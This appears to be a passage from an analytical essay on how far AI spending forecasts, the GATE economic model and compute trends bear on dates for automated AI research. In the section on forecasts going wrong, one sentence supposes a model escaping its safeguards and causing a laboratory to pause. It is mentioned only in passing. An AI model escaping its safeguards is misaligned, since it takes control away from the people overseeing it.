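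A correct spending forecast might also support the forecaster's date for automated AI research by showing that the forecaster understands AI. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a forecaster has a good model of AI progress. Forecasters with good models predict spending correctly 80 percent of the time, and other forecasters 50 percent of the time. After one correct forecast, the chance that this forecaster has a good model rises to 62 percent. If dates from good models are right 60 percent of the time and other dates 25 percent of the time, the chance that this forecaster's date is right rises from 42.5 to 46.5 percent.

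There are decent reasons to give forecasters this credit. Predicting very high spending years ahead often requires a view about how useful AI will be, since investors would probably have stopped paying if the models had disappointed them. Surprising predictions also deserve more credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that evidence implied by a hypothesis supports it more strongly the less likely the evidence seemed beforehand. Leopold Aschenbrenner's correct forecast of $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 therefore deserves more credit than the same forecast made in January 2026.

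But a forecaster can also get spending right by extending the past trend, without knowing anything about what the spending will achieve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. Sarma and colleagues take this as a sign that skill at short-term questions may not transfer to long-term ones. They also point out that nobody has data on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

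The record of linked forecasts so far also suggests giving a timeline little credit for a correct spending forecast, because people can forecast one link well and the next poorly. AI 2027's forecasts of compute were close, but progress in the other areas it covered may have averaged only about half the forecast pace. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts were close for spending and the price of compute but far off for algorithms.

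Several correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. If seven correct predictions were independent, they would raise the chance that the forecaster's model is good from 50 percent to 96 percent. But seven predictions about chips, clusters and training runs mostly repeat one prediction about compute, so they should count as little more than one success. A forecaster's record of predicting AI capabilities is much better evidence about their date for automated AI research.

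### Why companies spend so much

How much we can infer about the date from spending also depends on why spending is high. The spending could lead to more capable AI, follow from revenue that capable AI has already earned, or reflect what investors expect.

| Reason for high spending | Prediction | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| It produces capability | Progress speeds up after data centres open and slows when they open late | Progress at laboratories whose sites were delayed for local reasons |
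| AI revenue pays for it | Better models come first, then revenue, then spending | Dates of model releases, sales and compute contracts |
| Investors expect capability | Spending runs ahead of revenue and changes with investors' mood | Spending after a financial shock that doesn't affect AI itself |

A larger budget makes automated AI research arrive earlier only if spending produces capability. If spending follows revenue, a reader who already knows how good the models are and how much they earn learns little more from the budget, though that revenue can pay for more compute. If spending follows expectations, the budget is useful only to the extent that investors know something the reader doesn't.

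All three explanations are probably partly right. Revenue seems to have driven Anthropic's spending, since the company rented more compute while its customers wanted more than it could supply. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, though its forecasts imply revenue of only about $35 billion. The remaining $15 billion or so had to come from people who expect more revenue later.

It is harder to show how much capability the spending produces, because the companies with the most compute also have many of the best researchers. Accidental delays would be a good test because they are unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's ideas. If a missing backup generator delays a Texas data centre and the laboratory using it then falls behind its rivals, the missing compute is a likely cause. The test works only if the delay reduces compute for research, which a laboratory could prevent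 by diverting processors from serving customers.

The amount of spending is also a poor measure of investors' confidence. Sarma and colleagues note that a few very large companies now hold much of the capital and have few comparably attractive alternatives, so their spending may reflect the structure of the market as much as a belief that AI will soon transform the economy. This weakens the argument that the spending should be taken seriously because earlier AI booms never approached its scale. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

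### If automation is near, why not spend $25 trillion?

Current spending might instead suggest that investors don't expect AI to do most human work soon, because they would spend far more if they did. An economic model from Epoch AI, described in *GATE* (2025), seems to support this. It combines a model of how compute improves AI, a model of which tasks AI can take over, and a model of economic growth in which investment responds to AI progress.

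In GATE, more investment buys more compute and better algorithms. Models trained with more compute can automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker for the whole economy, chooses how much to invest to give a typical household the best life overall. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that the planner invests heavily before AI has produced much of value, because earlier automation is worth so much.

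Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. They explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation. As a rough illustration, if a year of full automation is worth $50 trillion, spending $25 trillion pays off when it brings automation forward by more than six months.

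Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned at most $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, which is less than 1 percent of world output. If investors behaved like GATE's planner, spending this low would suggest they consider full automation very unlikely or very distant.

Potlogea and Ho tested two reasons why real investors might spend less. They first assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value they create, which barely changed the result. They then added a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Investment fell to about 15 percent of world output, still around $16 trillion. According to GATE, even investors who see only a 50 percent chance of full automation should spend about 20 times as much as the four companies do.

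A gap that large is better evidence that GATE describes investors poorly than evidence of what investors believe. Potlogea and Ho suggest several other explanations, including fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and a tendency to follow the crowd. They can't tell which matters most and accept that investors may have noticed something important that the model leaves out. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But GATE's default settings also predicted economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

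Spending may also be lower for practical reasons. In their essay for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho call the $25 trillion figure dubious and note that GATE doesn't explicitly include the years it takes to build data centres and chip factories one after another. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Even an investor who is sure that automation will arrive in 2030 can't buy more chips than factories can make. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at only about $430 billion a year.

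Spending is evidence of what investors believe only if investors with different beliefs would spend different amounts. If chip supply and construction would hold spending near $700 billion whether investors expected automated research in 2030 or in 2045, we could infer almost nothing from that figure about which date they expect.

GATE can't test the link between compute and capability either, because it assumes one. In the basic version, AI can eventually do any task given enough compute and innovation. The model is still useful for working out what a rational planner would do if compute were sufficient.

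### When the spending forecast is wrong

If compute is necessary but not sufficient, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, a compute shortfall can rule out a date for automated AI research, but the date could still be wrong even if the spending forecast is correct. A correct spending forecast could still change the probability of that date as much as a shortfall would, or more.

Suppose an automated coder by 2030 is impossible unless compute stays on trend, and has a 50 percent chance if it does. If compute has a 30 percent chance of staying on trend, the overall probability starts at 15 percent. It rises by 35 points if compute stays on trend and falls by 15 if it doesn't. If compute has a 90 percent chance of staying on trend, the probability starts at 45 percent. It rises by only 5 points if compute stays on trend and falls by 45 if it doesn't. So the more confident people are in a spending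 forecast, the less they should revise their timelines when it comes true and the more they should revise them when it fails.

In practice, nobody knows the requirement precisely, so a shortfall rarely rules out a date. In the three-path example, learning only that compute has fallen below the trend lowers the chance for 2030 from 33 to 26 percent. Even on the stall path, the chance is 15 percent, because better algorithms might make up for the missing hardware.

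The cause of a shortfall can matter as much as its size. If investors cut spending because new models disappointed customers, the forecast date for automated AI research should move later, both because there is less compute and because AI is less capable than expected. If a laboratory stops using its chips because a model has escaped its safeguards, the pause delays progress, but the escape suggests that AI is more capable than expected, so the date could move earlier or later.

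### Forecasts that affect spending

Like Moore's law, a popular spending forecast can help make itself true by giving companies a figure to match. Its success is then weaker evidence that the forecaster has a good model. In the earlier example, forecasters with good models got spending right 80 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. If the forecast itself attracts money, those figures might become 85 and 75 percent. One correct forecast would then raise the chance that the forecaster has a good model from 50 to only 53 percent, instead of 62.

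If a forecast helped cause the spending it predicted, that doesn't weaken the inference from compute to capability, since chips bought because of an exaggerated forecast work as well as any others. If compute speeds up research, the forecast may have made automation arrive sooner, even if its date for automation had no good basis.

The comparison with Moore's law has a limit, however. Chip makers aimed at the quantity the law predicted and could see each year whether they were on schedule. Companies can aim at a spending target in the same way, but meeting it doesn't guarantee an automated researcher. A forecast with an alarming date might also lead governments to restrict data centres or training, which could make both the spending forecast and the date wrong.

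### Observations that would test the link

Another year of spending on schedule would say little about how compute affects automated research. These observations would say more:

- **Capability after a compute slowdown.** If time horizons now double every four months and compute growth halves, Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts a doubling time of eight months. If algorithms improve regardless of compute, it should be about five and a half. After a year the two predictions differ by only 0.7 doublings, so testing them would take several models or several years.
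- **Accidental delays.** A laboratory that loses research compute because of late equipment or a local ban should fall behind similar laboratories whose sites open on time.
- **Sudden gains in compute.** If a laboratory rents a large data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, its progress should speed up relative to its rivals within a few model releases.
- **Unfamiliar tasks at larger scale.** Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence on scaling to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If those models improve on familiar benchmarks but still fail at new kinds of problem, more compute may not be enough for automated research.
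- **Research output as AI does more of the work.** If the share of research that AI does keeps rising but algorithms improve no faster, the extra automation may only be keeping progress at its current pace.
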